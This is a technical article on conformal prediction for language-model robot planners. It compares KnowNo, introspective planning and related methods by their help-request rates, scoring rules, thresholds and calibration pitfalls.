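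| Mostly clear | 80% | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 |

If the robot always picks the top option, it succeeds in 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 68% of tasks. The user wants 80%. The next most probable option anywhere is the 0.25 in the mostly clear tasks, so the sets with the smallest average size add that one first. Each addition gains 0.25, so closing the gap of 12 points takes additions in 48% of all tasks. The robot asks in 48% of tasks and the average set holds 1.48 options. (Because of ties, this requires choosing at random which of the mostly clear tasks get the second option.)

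Alternatively, the robot could ask in every murky task, showing all five options, and act alone in the rest. It would succeed in 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% of tasks and ask in only 20%. The average set would be larger, at 1.8 options. Wang and colleagues account for the burden of an interruption in their singleton-optimized score by penalizing any set with more than one label. In one of their illustrations with ten possible labels, the set jumps from one label to seven as the required coverage rises.

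Empty sets are another case where the theorem doesn't carry over to a robot. An empty set has size zero, so minimising average size favours it over a set with one option, but KnowNo's robot asks for help when the set is empty. This matters when the model is more accurate than the target requires. Dabah and Tirer's two classifiers for an easy dataset with ten kinds of image were right about 95% of the time. At a 90% target, their average set held only 0.91 labels, so at least 9% of the sets must have been empty. A robot with scores like these would ask for help in all of those cases, although it could have beaten the target by always acting on its top option. Sadinle and colleagues suggest filling empty sets with the choice of an ordinary classifier. In a planner, that would mean acting on the top option, which removes these requests and can only raise coverage. However, the robot would then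 act without help when it had no strong candidate.

The theorem concerns coverage over all cases combined, so the smallest sets that meet the target may often miss rare cases. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of the data. Sets that meet the overall target can cover the common class almost always but the rare one seldom. For a robot, the rare class could be an unusual but legitimate meaning of an instruction. Sadinle and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each class, which gives each class its own coverage guarantee.

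### The floor set by ambiguity

Better scores cannot remove every help request, because some instructions are ambiguous. Suppose 60% of instructions are clear and the other 40% have two equally likely meanings. A perfect model gives the right action a score of 1 when the instruction is clear, and gives each meaning a score of 0.5 when it is ambiguous. If the robot never asks for help, it succeeds on all the clear instructions and half the ambiguous ones, or 80% in total.

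The planner therefore can't reach an 85% target without help. Asking for help in an ambiguous task raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, so asking in 10% of all tasks adds at most five percentage points to the overall success rate. The planner must ask in at least 10% of tasks to reach 85%, 20% to reach 90%, and 30% to reach 95%. No model can do better without more information about what the user wants, such as a record of earlier choices.

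The threshold rule does not reach this minimum. With perfect scores, the true option scores 0.5 in 40% of the calibration cases and 1 in the rest. The lowest 15% are all in the first group, so the threshold is 0.5. Both meanings reach that threshold in every ambiguous task, so the robot asks for help in all of them, which is 40% of tasks. It succeeds every time, well above the target. The result would be the same for any target from just above 60%, including 80%, which the robot could meet by guessing.

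The ties cause the overshoot. Sadinle and colleagues assume there are no ties in their main theorem, but note that a randomised rule can meet the target exactly when ties occur. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* builds in randomisation, using one random draw per task for all its options, so in this example the set includes either both meanings or neither. Under a different rule, the robot could ask for help in a quarter of the ambiguous tasks and keep one meaning at random in the others.

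| Treatment of the two tied meanings | Sets with two options | Empty sets | Tasks with a request | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both every time (KnowNo's rule) | 40% | 0% | 40% | 1.40 | 100% |
| One random draw keeps both or neither | 25% | 15% | 40% | 1.10 | 85% |
| Keep both in a quarter of ambiguous tasks, one at random in the rest | 10% | 0% | 10% | 1.10 | 85% |

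The two randomised rules have the same average set size and the same coverage, so the theorem of Sadinle and colleagues gives no reason to prefer either. But if the robot asks for help whenever its set is empty, one rule leads to four times as many requests as the other.

Whether 10% is the better help rate depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with the inconvenience of a question. To keep the rate at 10%, the robot has to guess in 30% of all tasks, and it gets half of those wrong. Under KnowNo's rule, it asks for help in those tasks, where the instructions really are ambiguous, and its success rate is 15 percentage points higher.

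Real scores seldom tie exactly, but small, meaningless differences between them can have the same effect as a coin toss. Suppose the model in this example arbitrarily favors one meaning in each ambiguous task, scoring it 0.5 + d and the other 0.5 − d, where d is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and is unrelated to what the user wants. The true-option scores in these tasks are then spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and a 15% allowance puts the threshold at 0.45. The lower-scoring meaning reaches the threshold only when d is at most 0.05, which happens in a quarter of the ambiguous tasks. The help rate drops from 40% to exactly the minimum of 10%, and success drops from 100% to 85%. The robot asks less even though these scores are worse than the perfect ones, because it now acts on a preference as arbitrary as the one for top drawers.

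## Choosing a confidence score and a rule for forming the set

KnowNo scores an action by the probability of its answer letter, but conformal prediction works with any number a planner can assign to an option. A designer must therefore choose which score to compute and how to turn the scores into a prediction set. The coverage guarantee holds for any score, so a poor choice increases help requests and computation rather than reducing coverage.

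| Score | How the planner gets it | Scoring calls for five options | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Probability of the option's letter | 1 | Yes |
| Whole sentence | Product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the action's description | 5 | Yes |
| Length-normalised sentence | The same probabilities, averaged per token | 5 | Yes |
| Sample frequency | Share of repeated runs that choose the option | 20 in KnowNo's test | No |
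| Stated confidence | The model's written judgement of its own answer | 1 | No |
| Feasibility-weighted letter | Letter probability times an estimate that the action is possible | 1, plus up to 1 per option | Yes |

### Letters against whole sentences

Ren and colleagues compared the first three scores in their simulation with blocks and bowls, using PaLM-2L and ε = 0.15. The instructions were vague about an attribute (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), a direction or a number. The model generated the options the same way each time, and only the scoring differed. Each cell gives the help rate, with the mean set size in brackets.

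| Ambiguity | Variance of option length | Answer letter | Raw sentence | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 18% (1.18) | 32% (1.33) | 36% (1.35) |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 69% (2.23) | 82% (2.50) | 88% (2.67) |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 79% (2.17) | 100% (4.06) | 100% (4.06) |

Raw sentence scores are biased against long options. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an action of 8 tokens scores 0.17 and one of 16 tokens scores 0.03, even though the model is equally sure of each token. Numeric instructions produce options of very different lengths, because describing how to move three bowls takes more words than describing how to move two. When the user means three, the right action gets a low score. If the calibration set contains enough of these cases, the threshold drops for every task, and short wrong options then pass it easily. With numeric instructions, the average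 prediction set held about four of the five options.

Ren and colleagues observed that the sentence scores did worse where option lengths varied more. This is true of set size, where using these scores added 0.15, 0.27 and 1.89 options in the three settings. The pattern is less clear for the help rate, which rose by 14, 13 and 21 points and reached its ceiling of 100% in the third setting.

The length-normalised score was perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a low perplexity means high confidence. Perplexity removes the penalty in the example above, since both actions average 0.8 per token. Yet it did not reduce help requests, and Ren and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the raw score. They suggest that the multiple-choice format, besides removing length bias, also draws more accurate confidence from the model.

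If all options had the same number of tokens, normalising scores by length would apply the same increasing transformation to every score and leave the prediction sets unchanged. In the attribute setting, option lengths varied little, so normalising had little to correct. Raw sentence scores still led to almost twice as many help requests as letter scores, so most of that gap must have a cause other than length.

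One candidate is wording. A sentence's probability depends on how natural the phrasing is as well as on whether the action is right. Ren and colleagues point out that a plan to put a sponge in a drawer can mention opening the drawer either first or last without changing the action. A model that is sure of the action still has to divide its probability between the two wordings. The options also don't compete directly. The model scores each sentence as a continuation of "I will", without the other options in front of it, so an odd instruction can lower all five scores at once. Letter scores always add up to 1, which makes them easier to compare with a single threshold across tasks. (The option "not listed here" is a further problem, because it makes no sense after "I will".)

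Normalising can also introduce the opposite bias. Suppose an action contains one badly wrong token with probability 0.1, and every other token has probability 0.9. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.68 if the action has 8 tokens and 0.78 if it has 16, so the same error lowers the longer action's score less.

Scores based on letters can also be biased, as GPT-3.5's were towards D and E. Shuffling the options stops the bias from always favouring the same kind of action, but the scores for any one list are still biased. A planner could score each list in several orders and average each action's scores, which takes one call per order.

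### When the model hides its probabilities

All three of these scores require token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on conformal prediction for language models. They explain that models with public weights, such as the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, allow direct access to these numbers. Closed models, among which they list GPT-5, Claude Opus and Gemini, may return token probabilities or only the generated text. Access can differ between models, so a designer should check the exact model and version before building a planner on letter scores. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens can also cause trouble, because a letter outside that list gets no score. (If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the letter's probability also changes in meaning,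 which is a separate problem.)

One substitute is to run the model repeatedly and count its answers, as Ren and colleagues did with Ensemble Set. At the looser settings, this method had a high success rate with little help, but it needed 20 times as much computation as the other methods.

Its 20 runs were also too few to prevent right options from scoring zero, which can collapse a conformal threshold. If each run has a 5% chance of choosing the right option, there is a 36% chance that all 20 will miss it. Adding a small constant to every score doesn't help, because the options that scored zero remain tied. Scores from 20 runs also can't distinguish 0.20 from 0.21, because the frequencies change in steps of 0.05.

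In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add a label called "everything else" for all answers that have not yet appeared in the samples. They estimate its probability with a Good–Turing estimator, which in its basic form is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. If three answers appear once each in 20 samples, the estimate is 15%. Their score adds "everything else" to the set only after all the sampled answers, because a set that contains it gives little information. They also stop sampling when another run would barely reduce the estimated chance of having missed the right answer, so easy questions need fewer calls.

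They tested the method on open-ended language tasks, not robots. In a planner, "everything else" could stand for the listed actions that no run chose, and the robot would then have to ask an open question such as "What should I do?" This would preserve coverage without a menu of every option, but the person would have to do more of the work.

In Ashby and colleagues' review, methods that don't use token probabilities had lower coverage error and smaller sets on average, although the reviewers had expected them to do worse. However, the advantage was larger for open-ended text than for closed tasks such as a planner's choice among five letters. The review also pools methods tested on different tasks and models, so it doesn't show that drawing 20 samples would work better than using a letter's probability on the same kitchen request.

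Asking the model how sure it is takes far less computation. Ren and colleagues tried two versions: Prompt Set, which asked the model to list the options that were possibly correct, and Binary, which had it name an action and then write "Certain" or "Uncertain". Prompt Set did worst overall, with a success rate of 35% on the spatial instructions. Binary did well at some success levels, but it gave the person no options to choose from, and neither method let the user set a target success rate. A planner could instead ask for a percentage for each option and calibrate a threshold on those numbers. A model that keeps writing 90% would create many ties, and each tie can put extra options in the set, though overconfidence alone would do no harm.

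A designer who prefers letter scores can also have a closed model propose the actions and an open model score their letters. The guarantee doesn't require the same model to do both, although a weak scorer would make the robot ask for help more often.

### Checking that the action is possible

A model may give a high score to an action involving an object that isn't there. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners*, multiply each letter probability by a feasibility score to reduce such errors. (The first version of the paper, *Towards Robots That Know When They Need Help*, used the older term "affordance" for what the scene makes possible.) They tried three ways of computing it:

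- The context check gives 1 if every object in the action is on the robot's list of detected objects, and 0 otherwise.
- The perception check uses a vision-language model's average confidence that the objects are in the camera image.
- The prompt check asks the language model whether the action is "possible and safe" and takes the probability of the answer "True".

In one of their illustrations, the user asks for "my coffee cup" in a room with a cup and a mug. The model gives 0.45 to picking up a "coffee cup", which is not among the detected objects, and 0.35 to picking up the mug. With a threshold of 0.21, both options would pass on these scores alone, and the robot would ask for help. Multiplying them by the feasibility scores, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.045 and 0.315, so only the mug passes and the robot acts without asking. But the user may have meant the plain cup, which was also in the room,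 and the feasibility check can't determine that.

Mullen and Manocha tested the method with GPT-4 on the tasks from the KnowNo paper. In simulation, the context check cut the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at a 60% success rate. They also ran the kitchen tasks on a wheeled TurtleBot, which had no arm, so a person placed the chosen objects in its basket. In these robot tests, the context and prompt checks together cut the help rate from 63% to 42% at a 70% success rate. The combination also improved on KnowNo with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo only for the prompt check raised the help rate by less than 4% on average.

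These reductions are large, but they don't show what would happen at an 85% target, because Mullen and Manocha compared the methods at equal success rates across many thresholds and didn't set any threshold by conformal prediction. They also counted a request only when the set held more than one option. Multiplying by a number below 1 lowers scores, so at a given threshold their method can produce empty sets where KnowNo would not, and the help rate leaves out any requests that result from those empty sets.

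The context check adds a risk in a conformal planner. If the object detector misses the bowl the user wants, the right action scores zero. The main tests assumed perfect perception, so they did not show this problem. In a separate trial of 20 scenarios, a vision-language model described the scene and invented objects in four of them. The perception check helped screen out these objects.

*LBAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2025), a later version of the method, uses Bayesian inference. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) trains small networks on the language model's internal features to estimate separately how clear a task is and how familiar it is to the model. A planner that receives only text from a closed model couldn't use this approach.

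### Cumulative sets in the kitchen

The rule matters even when the scores stay the same. The Simple Set baseline uses the same letter probabilities as KnowNo, but it adds options from the highest score down until their scores reach a chosen total. Both methods' results for the office kitchen appear below. The PaLM-2L versions ran on the robot, while the other two models only produced plans.

| Rule | Model | Correct plans | Mean set size | Help rate (per task) |
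|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Cumulative total | PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Never ask | PaLM-2L | 62% | – | 0% |
| Conformal threshold | PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| Conformal threshold | GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

Changing the rule added 14 points to the help rate, not much less than the 19 points added by switching to GPT-3.5. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) also found that help rates depended on the language model, in tests with GPT-3.5 and two Llama models.

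The cumulative rule makes the robot ask for help more often because the robot can act alone only if its top option's score reaches the required total. Ren and colleagues set that total to 0.76, which gave the same success in simulation as KnowNo with an 85% target. In the rotten apple example, the compost option scored 0.56, so a second option would have to enter the set however unlikely it was. Under the threshold rule, the robot can act alone if the second-highest score is low enough.

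A cumulative set can also produce strange questions. In one kitchen example, the user said "Bring me a bag of chips" when there were three kinds on the counter, any of which would do. KnowNo chose the multigrain chips. The cumulative set also included the option of putting the jalapeño chips in the recycling bin.

The gap is larger without careful tuning. In the food-sorting experiment, a cumulative total of 0.58 matched KnowNo's planning success of 76%, but the robot asked for help at 72% of steps, against KnowNo's 58%. When Ren and colleagues set the total to 0.75, the nominal target, the robot asked at 87% of steps.

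Conformal calibration can give cumulative sets a coverage guarantee, and their coverage can vary less with set size than under the threshold rule. Wang and colleagues grouped images by the size of their prediction sets and measured how far coverage in the worst group strayed from a 95% target. For one ImageNet classifier, the deviation was 19.7 percentage points with the threshold rule but 3.1 with RAPS, a calibrated cumulative rule that penalises large sets. However, RAPS sets averaged 8.57 labels, compared with 2.28 for the threshold rule. A designer worried about uneven coverage might accept the longer questions that larger sets produce.

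### Rules that favour a single option

Wang and colleagues' singleton-optimised rule charges directly for interruptions. For a set of the k most probable options, the cost is

λk + (1 if k > 1) − η × (total probability of the k options).

Here λ is the penalty for each option in the set, the 1 is the penalty for having more than one, and η is the reward for the probability the set covers. The optimal set is small when η is low and grows as η rises. An option's nonconformity is the value of η at which it first enters the set. The usual conformal quantile then fixes one value of η for all tasks, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

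The robot with murky and mostly clear tasks shows the effect. In its murky tasks, which made up 20% of the total, one option had a probability of 0.40 and four had 0.15 each. In its mostly clear tasks, the two options had 0.75 and 0.25. With λ = 0.5, going from one option to all five in a murky task adds a penalty of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and gains 0.60 of probability, so it becomes worthwhile at η = 3/0.60 = 5. Stopping at two, three or four options would require a higher η. Adding the second option in a mostly clear task adds a penalty of 1.5 and gains 0.25, so it becomes worthwhile at η = 6. At η = 5 the robot therefore asks only in the murky tasks. It reaches the 80% target with a help rate of 20%, whereas the sets with the smallest average size required 48%.

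At λ = 0, every set contains either the top option alone or the entire list. As λ grows, the rule approaches KnowNo's threshold rule. Wang and colleagues chose a value in between using separate tuning data. Their test closest to a planner used answer-letter probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on four-option exam questions with a 95% target:

| Rule | Coverage | Mean set size | Sets with more than one option |
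|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, uncalibrated | 96.5% | 2.65 | 74.5% |
| Cumulative, calibrated (RAPS) | 95.0% | 2.60 | 77.9% |
| Threshold | 95.0% | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Singleton-optimised | 95.0% | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| One option or all four (λ = 0) | 95.0% | 2.63 | 54.4% |

Empty sets were extremely rare, so the last column is close to the help rate of a robot that asks whenever its set doesn't hold exactly one option. Such a robot would ask for help about 9 fewer times per 100 questions with the singleton-optimised rule than with the threshold rule. The cumulative rules do worst here too, although the model is newer than KnowNo's and the task is different.

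The remaining questions list more options. By these averages, a set with more than one option holds about 3.1 of the four answers under the threshold rule and 3.5 under the singleton-optimised rule. Under the singleton-optimised rule, a person choosing a robot's next action would often see nearly all the options, including some that the threshold rule would have left out.

The new rule weighs the probabilities themselves against fixed penalties, whereas KnowNo's threshold rule depends only on the order of the scores. Better calibration could therefore reduce help requests under the new rule.

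Wang and colleagues did not test robots, and they had far more labelled data than most robot builders would have. They used 4,000 questions to choose λ and another 5,000 to calibrate, while KnowNo's experiments used 400 scenarios each. With only 400, a designer would have to either set some aside for choosing λ, leaving fewer for the threshold, or fix λ without looking at the calibration cases.

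## Introspective planning, which retrieves reasoning examples before scoring

Introspective planning, which Liang and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps the scoring method but changes the text the model is given before scoring. The prompt includes three worked examples from similar tasks. The model generates an explanation of which options are acceptable in the new task, then picks a letter. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and still uses KnowNo's rule to form the prediction set.

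### Writing the examples

The examples come from a knowledge base of solved tasks that the designer builds before the robot starts work. For each task, people have identified every option that follows the instruction and is safe. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model reads the scene and the instruction and writes candidate actions, as in KnowNo.
2. The prompt then gives the letters of all the valid options, and the model writes a rationale, which is a few sentences on why those options are right.
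3. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings.
4. The software stores the scene, the options, the rationale and the valid letters under that embedding.

One rationale in the prompt for step 2 is for the instruction "Put that drink in the top drawer", with an orange soda, a Pepsi and an apple on the counter. Two options are valid, one for each drink, because "that drink" could refer to either. An entry like this records the reason for the ambiguity along with the right answers.

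### From a new instruction to a prediction set

When a new instruction arrives, the planner computes its embedding and retrieves the three entries with the closest embeddings. The model generates candidate actions for the new task and, with the three entries in its prompt, explains which actions comply with the instruction and are safe. The planner then gives the model the scene, the candidate actions and this explanation in a final prompt that calls for a single-letter answer, and applies the conformal threshold to the letter probabilities.

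For "Put the ipad in the microwave for drying", the planner retrieved entries about drying a shirt in the microwave, warming food on a plate and placing a bowl in the microwave. The shirt entry explains that the instruction is unsafe and that the right choice is "an option not listed here". The model wrote almost the same explanation for the iPad and chose the same option. (The prompt for these tasks also includes a sentence telling the model to pick that option when an instruction is unsafe, so the shirt entry may not deserve all the credit.)

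In another of Liang and colleagues' illustrations, the user says "Please bake some cookies for me!" and glass, metal and plastic trays sit next to an oven. The explanation rules out the plastic tray. The model then gives 0.58 to the metal tray, 0.32 to the glass tray, 0.04 to the plastic tray and 0.03 to each of the other two options. Only the metal and glass trays score above the threshold of 0.15, so the robot asks which one to use.

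The embedding covers only the instruction, not the scene. "Place the bowl in the microwave" therefore retrieves the same three entries whether the counter holds one bowl or several, and the model has to infer from the scene whether the examples apply.

### Why the threshold should rise

KnowNo's model chooses an option letter immediately after reading the options. If an explanation comes first and concludes that only option C complies, most of the probability should go to C. The true option's score then rises and the runner-up's score falls. In an ambiguous task, a good explanation names both valid options, and ideally the probability splits between them so that both pass the threshold.

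If explanations raise the low scores that the true option gets in hard calibration cases, the threshold rises and the robot asks for help less often, even in tasks where the explanation made no difference. Liang and colleagues found this pattern on two datasets, Mobile Manipulation and Safe Mobile Manipulation, where introspective planning had a higher threshold, smaller prediction sets and fewer help requests than KnowNo.

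A wrong explanation can instead take nearly all the probability away from the right option. On a third dataset, where a simulated robot moves blocks and bowls, performance dropped sharply for introspective planning and two other conformal planners as the target approached 100%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a few very difficult examples that confused the model and made the threshold collapse.

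### What the human labels add

The model could write the stored explanations without seeing the right answers, so that people wouldn't have to label the training tasks. Liang and colleagues tested this with a baseline called Retrieval-Q-CoT, which also retrieves reasoning from similar tasks, but uses reasoning the model wrote unaided. If the model misinterprets a training task, its mistaken explanation goes into the store, and retrieval later adds it to the prompts for similar tasks. Labels prevent most of these errors, because the model has to explain an answer that a person has already chosen.

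The table compares the two methods without conformal prediction, with the model simply listing the options it considers valid.

| Test set and model | Success, unaided reasoning | Success, labelled reasoning | Exact sets, unaided | Exact sets, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Manipulation, GPT-3.5 | 73.0% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 78.5% |
| Mobile Manipulation, GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 99.5% | 84.0% | 94.5% |
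| Safe Mobile Manipulation, GPT-3.5 | 66.0% | 91.0% | 47.0% | 80.5% |
| Safe Mobile Manipulation, GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | 96.5% | 81.5% | 93.0% |

Labelled reasoning raised success by 19 and 25 points with GPT-3.5. The gains with GPT-4 Turbo were smaller, at 3 and 8.5 points, partly because it had less room for improvement. But the labels still made a large difference to GPT-4 Turbo on a separate test set of only safety-related tasks, where it succeeded in 55% of them with unaided reasoning and 93% with labelled reasoning.

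The comparison doesn't show how much the rationales contribute. Each retrieved entry contains both the correct letters and a rationale, and none of the baselines retrieves labelled tasks without rationales. The correct letters alone might account for much of the gain.

The labels also reflect the labellers' opinions, which then affect later tasks. One of the three entries retrieved for the iPad, about warming food, labels a plastic or ceramic plate as acceptable in the microwave, but not a melamine one. A household that keeps all plastic out of the microwave would need different labels.

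### Results at an 85% target

On Safe Mobile Manipulation, Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo and introspective planning with GPT-4 Turbo, both with conformal prediction and an 85% target.

| | KnowNo | Introspective planning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Help rate (per task) | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Overask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% |
| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% |

Over the 200 test tasks, the robot made 126 help requests instead of 155. It also succeeded on six more tasks, a gain of three percentage points that could be chance, so introspective planning did not lower its help rate by accepting more failures. Most of the reduction was in questions about clear instructions, as on Mobile Manipulation.

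The overstep rate again fell mainly because introspective planning acted alone more often, in 74 tasks compared with 45 for KnowNo. If the rates apply to those totals, each planner made roughly 16 wrong decisions.

The help rate here leaves out empty sets, which a higher threshold makes more likely, but this omission can't account for the whole drop. An empty set never contains the action the user wants, so it counts as a failure, and introspective planning failed in only 25 tasks. Even if all 25 had empty sets and each counted as a help request, the total would be 151 tasks, or 75.5%, still below KnowNo's 77.5%.

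With GPT-3.5, the help rate on the same dataset fell from 94.0% under KnowNo to 71.5% under introspective planning. Only 10.0% of KnowNo's sets were exact, and 83.5% contained an option that departed from the instruction. At the same target, introspective planning with GPT-3.5 asked for help less often than KnowNo did with GPT-4 Turbo. Better examples may therefore help a designer with a weak model more than an upgrade would, although both models date from 2023 or earlier.

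Two published cases show how the sets changed. In the first, the user asks, "Could you place the bowl on the stove?" KnowNo's set contained the metal bowl, the plastic bowl and "an option not listed here". Introspective planning generated an explanation that plastic could melt or catch fire, and its set contained only the metal bowl. In the second, the user says "Bring me the sponge" when there is a clean sponge and a dirty one. KnowNo chose the clean one without asking, while introspective planning kept both and asked. Asking was necessary according to the dataset's labels, though many people would be happy with a robot that just brought the clean sponge.

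### Labels, tokens and unfamiliar tasks

The knowledge base can be fairly small. Liang and colleagues used 400 entries in their main experiments and also tried 10, 50, 100 and 200 with GPT-3.5. On Mobile Manipulation, 100 entries were enough for satisfactory results. Going beyond 200 brought no gain there and small gains on the safety version. These tests measured success and exact sets, so they don't show how many entries it takes to raise the conformal threshold.

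Each knowledge base entry requires more labelling than a KnowNo calibration case, because it needs labels for every valid option, not only the action the user wants.

The method also makes each decision slower and more expensive. In one published prompt, the three retrieved entries come to about 400 words, and the model then writes an explanation of about 110 words for the new task, where KnowNo needs only a letter. The planner can't get the letter scores until the explanation is finished. Liang and colleagues' token costs cover only the version without conformal prediction. The conformal version needs another prompt to score the letters, and that prompt has to include the explanation again.

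With GPT-4 Turbo, introspective planning without conformal prediction succeeded on 92.0% of 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, down from 99.5% on the ordinary test set. With GPT-3.5, success fell from 92.0% to 88.0%. The retrieved examples evidently helped with objects not in the knowledge base. In one such task, the user wanted a caffeinated, citrus-flavoured drink. The planner retrieved entries about fizzy, caffeinated and sweet drinks, and the model correctly chose a Mountain Dew.

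Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't properly separate uncertainty about safety from uncertainty about what the user wants. A prediction set with two bowls looks the same whether choosing the wrong one would cause a minor annoyance or a fire hazard. They warn that using the method in safety-critical systems could lead to behaviour that is not safe enough.

### Asking the model to list the valid options

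The version without conformal prediction is called direct prediction. After its explanation, the model writes down every option it considers valid, and the robot asks for help if there is more than one. The planner uses no letter scores and has no threshold. With GPT-4 Turbo, Liang and colleagues got better success rates this way than with conformal prediction:

| Test set | Version | Success | Help rate (per task) |
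|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Mobile Manipulation | Conformal, 85% target | 87.5% | 63.0% |
| Safe Mobile Manipulation | Direct | 96.5% | 67.5% |
| Mobile Manipulation | Conformal, 85% target | 83.0% | 60.5% |
| Mobile Manipulation | Direct | 99.5% | 68.5% |

On the safety version, direct prediction had 18 more successes with 9 more help requests. On Mobile Manipulation, it had 33 more successes with 16 more requests. Even if every extra request had turned a failure into a success, that would explain only about half of each gain. The rest must come from asking about different tasks, offering better options or making better choices without help. The 68.5% help rate on Mobile Manipulation happens to match the inferred share of ambiguous tasks in that test set.

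Part of the gap comes from the success target. A conformal planner that uses its full 15% error allowance can't succeed in 96.5% of tasks, and Liang and colleagues set no such allowance for the direct version.

The scoring prompt may explain some of the rest. Direct prediction lets the model name two options, whereas the scoring prompt calls for a single letter. Suppose the explanation lists both B and C as valid, but the model then gives 0.92 to B and 0.06 to C. With a threshold of 0.15, the conformal planner would carry out B without asking, while the direct planner would write "B, C" and ask for help. Such cases would fit the exact set rates on Mobile Manipulation, which were 94.5% for direct prediction and 53.5% for the conformal version.

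These results don't show which version needs less help, because the success rates differ. A fair comparison would use the same model, tasks and explanations for both versions, and match their success rates before comparing help requests. Since direct prediction has only one setting, one could raise the conformal target until the conformal planner also succeeded in about 96.5% of a separate set of tasks, then compare help rates on fresh tasks. The comparison should include requests from empty sets and repeat the calibration with several draws of labelled tasks, because a single unlucky draw can shift the threshold and therefore the help rate.

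A designer might still prefer the conformal version because its user can choose a target success rate, such as 85% with fewer questions or 95% with more questions. The direct planner doesn't have this setting, and its 96.5% is a test result rather than a guaranteed rate.

### Calibrating on whole sets of valid options

Liang and colleagues tried to make conformal prediction target the full set of valid options, as direct prediction does. The ordinary guarantee covers only the one action the user wants, so a prediction set can count as a success while leaving out other valid options.

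In the multi-label version, the candidates are sets of options instead of single options. Five options form 31 non-empty sets. The planner prompts the language model to judge whether each set contains all the valid options and no others, and the probability of the answer "Y" is the set's score. Calibration finds a threshold from the scores of the correct sets. For a new task, the planner keeps every set that reaches the threshold, and these include the correct one at the target rate.

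The robot acts without asking for help only if the collection contains one set with one option. Suppose the user says "Bring me a Coke" and the planner keeps two sets, one with just the Coke and one with the Coke and the Sprite. The collection includes the correct set, so the guarantee holds, but the robot asks a needless question. A low threshold is much more likely to let in a wrong candidate when there are 31 candidates instead of 5. Scoring every set also takes up to 31 queries per decision, compared with one for ordinary letter scoring.

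The attempt did not close the gap with direct prediction. On Mobile Manipulation with GPT-4 Turbo, introspective planning had a lower overask rate than KnowNo and Retrieval-Q-CoT at targets from 70% to 95%, but all three used the multi-label method. The overstepping results changed between versions of the paper. In February 2024, Liang and colleagues reported that Retrieval-Q-CoT did not overstep at any target. In a later version, introspective planning overstepped less than both other methods at every target.

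### A later system, and a test for planners without a threshold

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also combines retrieved examples with a calibrated rule for asking for help. Its system, R2-VLA, works with models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. It retrieves expert demonstrations, and a small added network estimates how far the model's next movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot asks an expert for the movement.

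The paper gives a reason not to rely on retrieval alone. Given the instruction "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet", an earlier system retrieved demonstrations of the same task but still moved the bowl away from the cabinet. R2-VLA's network therefore also trains on deliberately bad retrievals, such as demonstrations of the wrong task or of a similar-looking scene with a different goal. Across three models and four groups of simulated tasks, R2-VLA's average success rate was 9.2 to 11.2 points higher than the earlier system's, which could not ask for help. These experiments don't test introspective planning, so they don't show whether its lower help rates hold for newer language models.

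R2-VLA's way of choosing a threshold is useful here because it would also work for direct prediction. It runs the robot on calibration tasks and counts the failures at each candidate threshold. It then computes how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly the user's limit. If the probability is very small, the threshold passes. Among the thresholds that pass, the system picks the one with the fewest requests. (It uses a stricter cut-off when it tries many thresholds, since one of them could pass by luck.)

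Nothing in this test requires letter scores. On Safe Mobile Manipulation, direct prediction with GPT-4 Turbo failed in 7 of 200 tasks. The calculation gives the following probabilities:

| Success target | Failures expected in 200 tasks at the limit | Probability of 7 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30 | Less than one in a million |
| 90% | 20 | About 0.0005 |
| 95% | 10 | About 0.21 |

The direct planner would easily pass at 90% but not at 95%. It can therefore have its own statistical assurance, provided that new tasks come from the same source as the 200 test tasks and that nobody used those test tasks to improve the prompts. However, it has no way to accept a lower success rate in exchange for asking fewer questions.

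### If the calibration tasks are also in the knowledge base

The conformal version's help rate may look better than it is, because the same tasks may have been used for both calibration and the knowledge base. Liang and colleagues describe "the original calibration or training dataset" as 400 examples, and their knowledge base also has 400 entries. They do not mention excluding a task's own entry when the planner retrieves examples for it.

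Without such an exclusion, a calibration task would always retrieve itself, because no other instruction could have a closer embedding. The prompt would contain the same scene with the correct options and an explanation of why they are correct. The model could largely copy the answer, so the score for the true option would be higher than on a new task.

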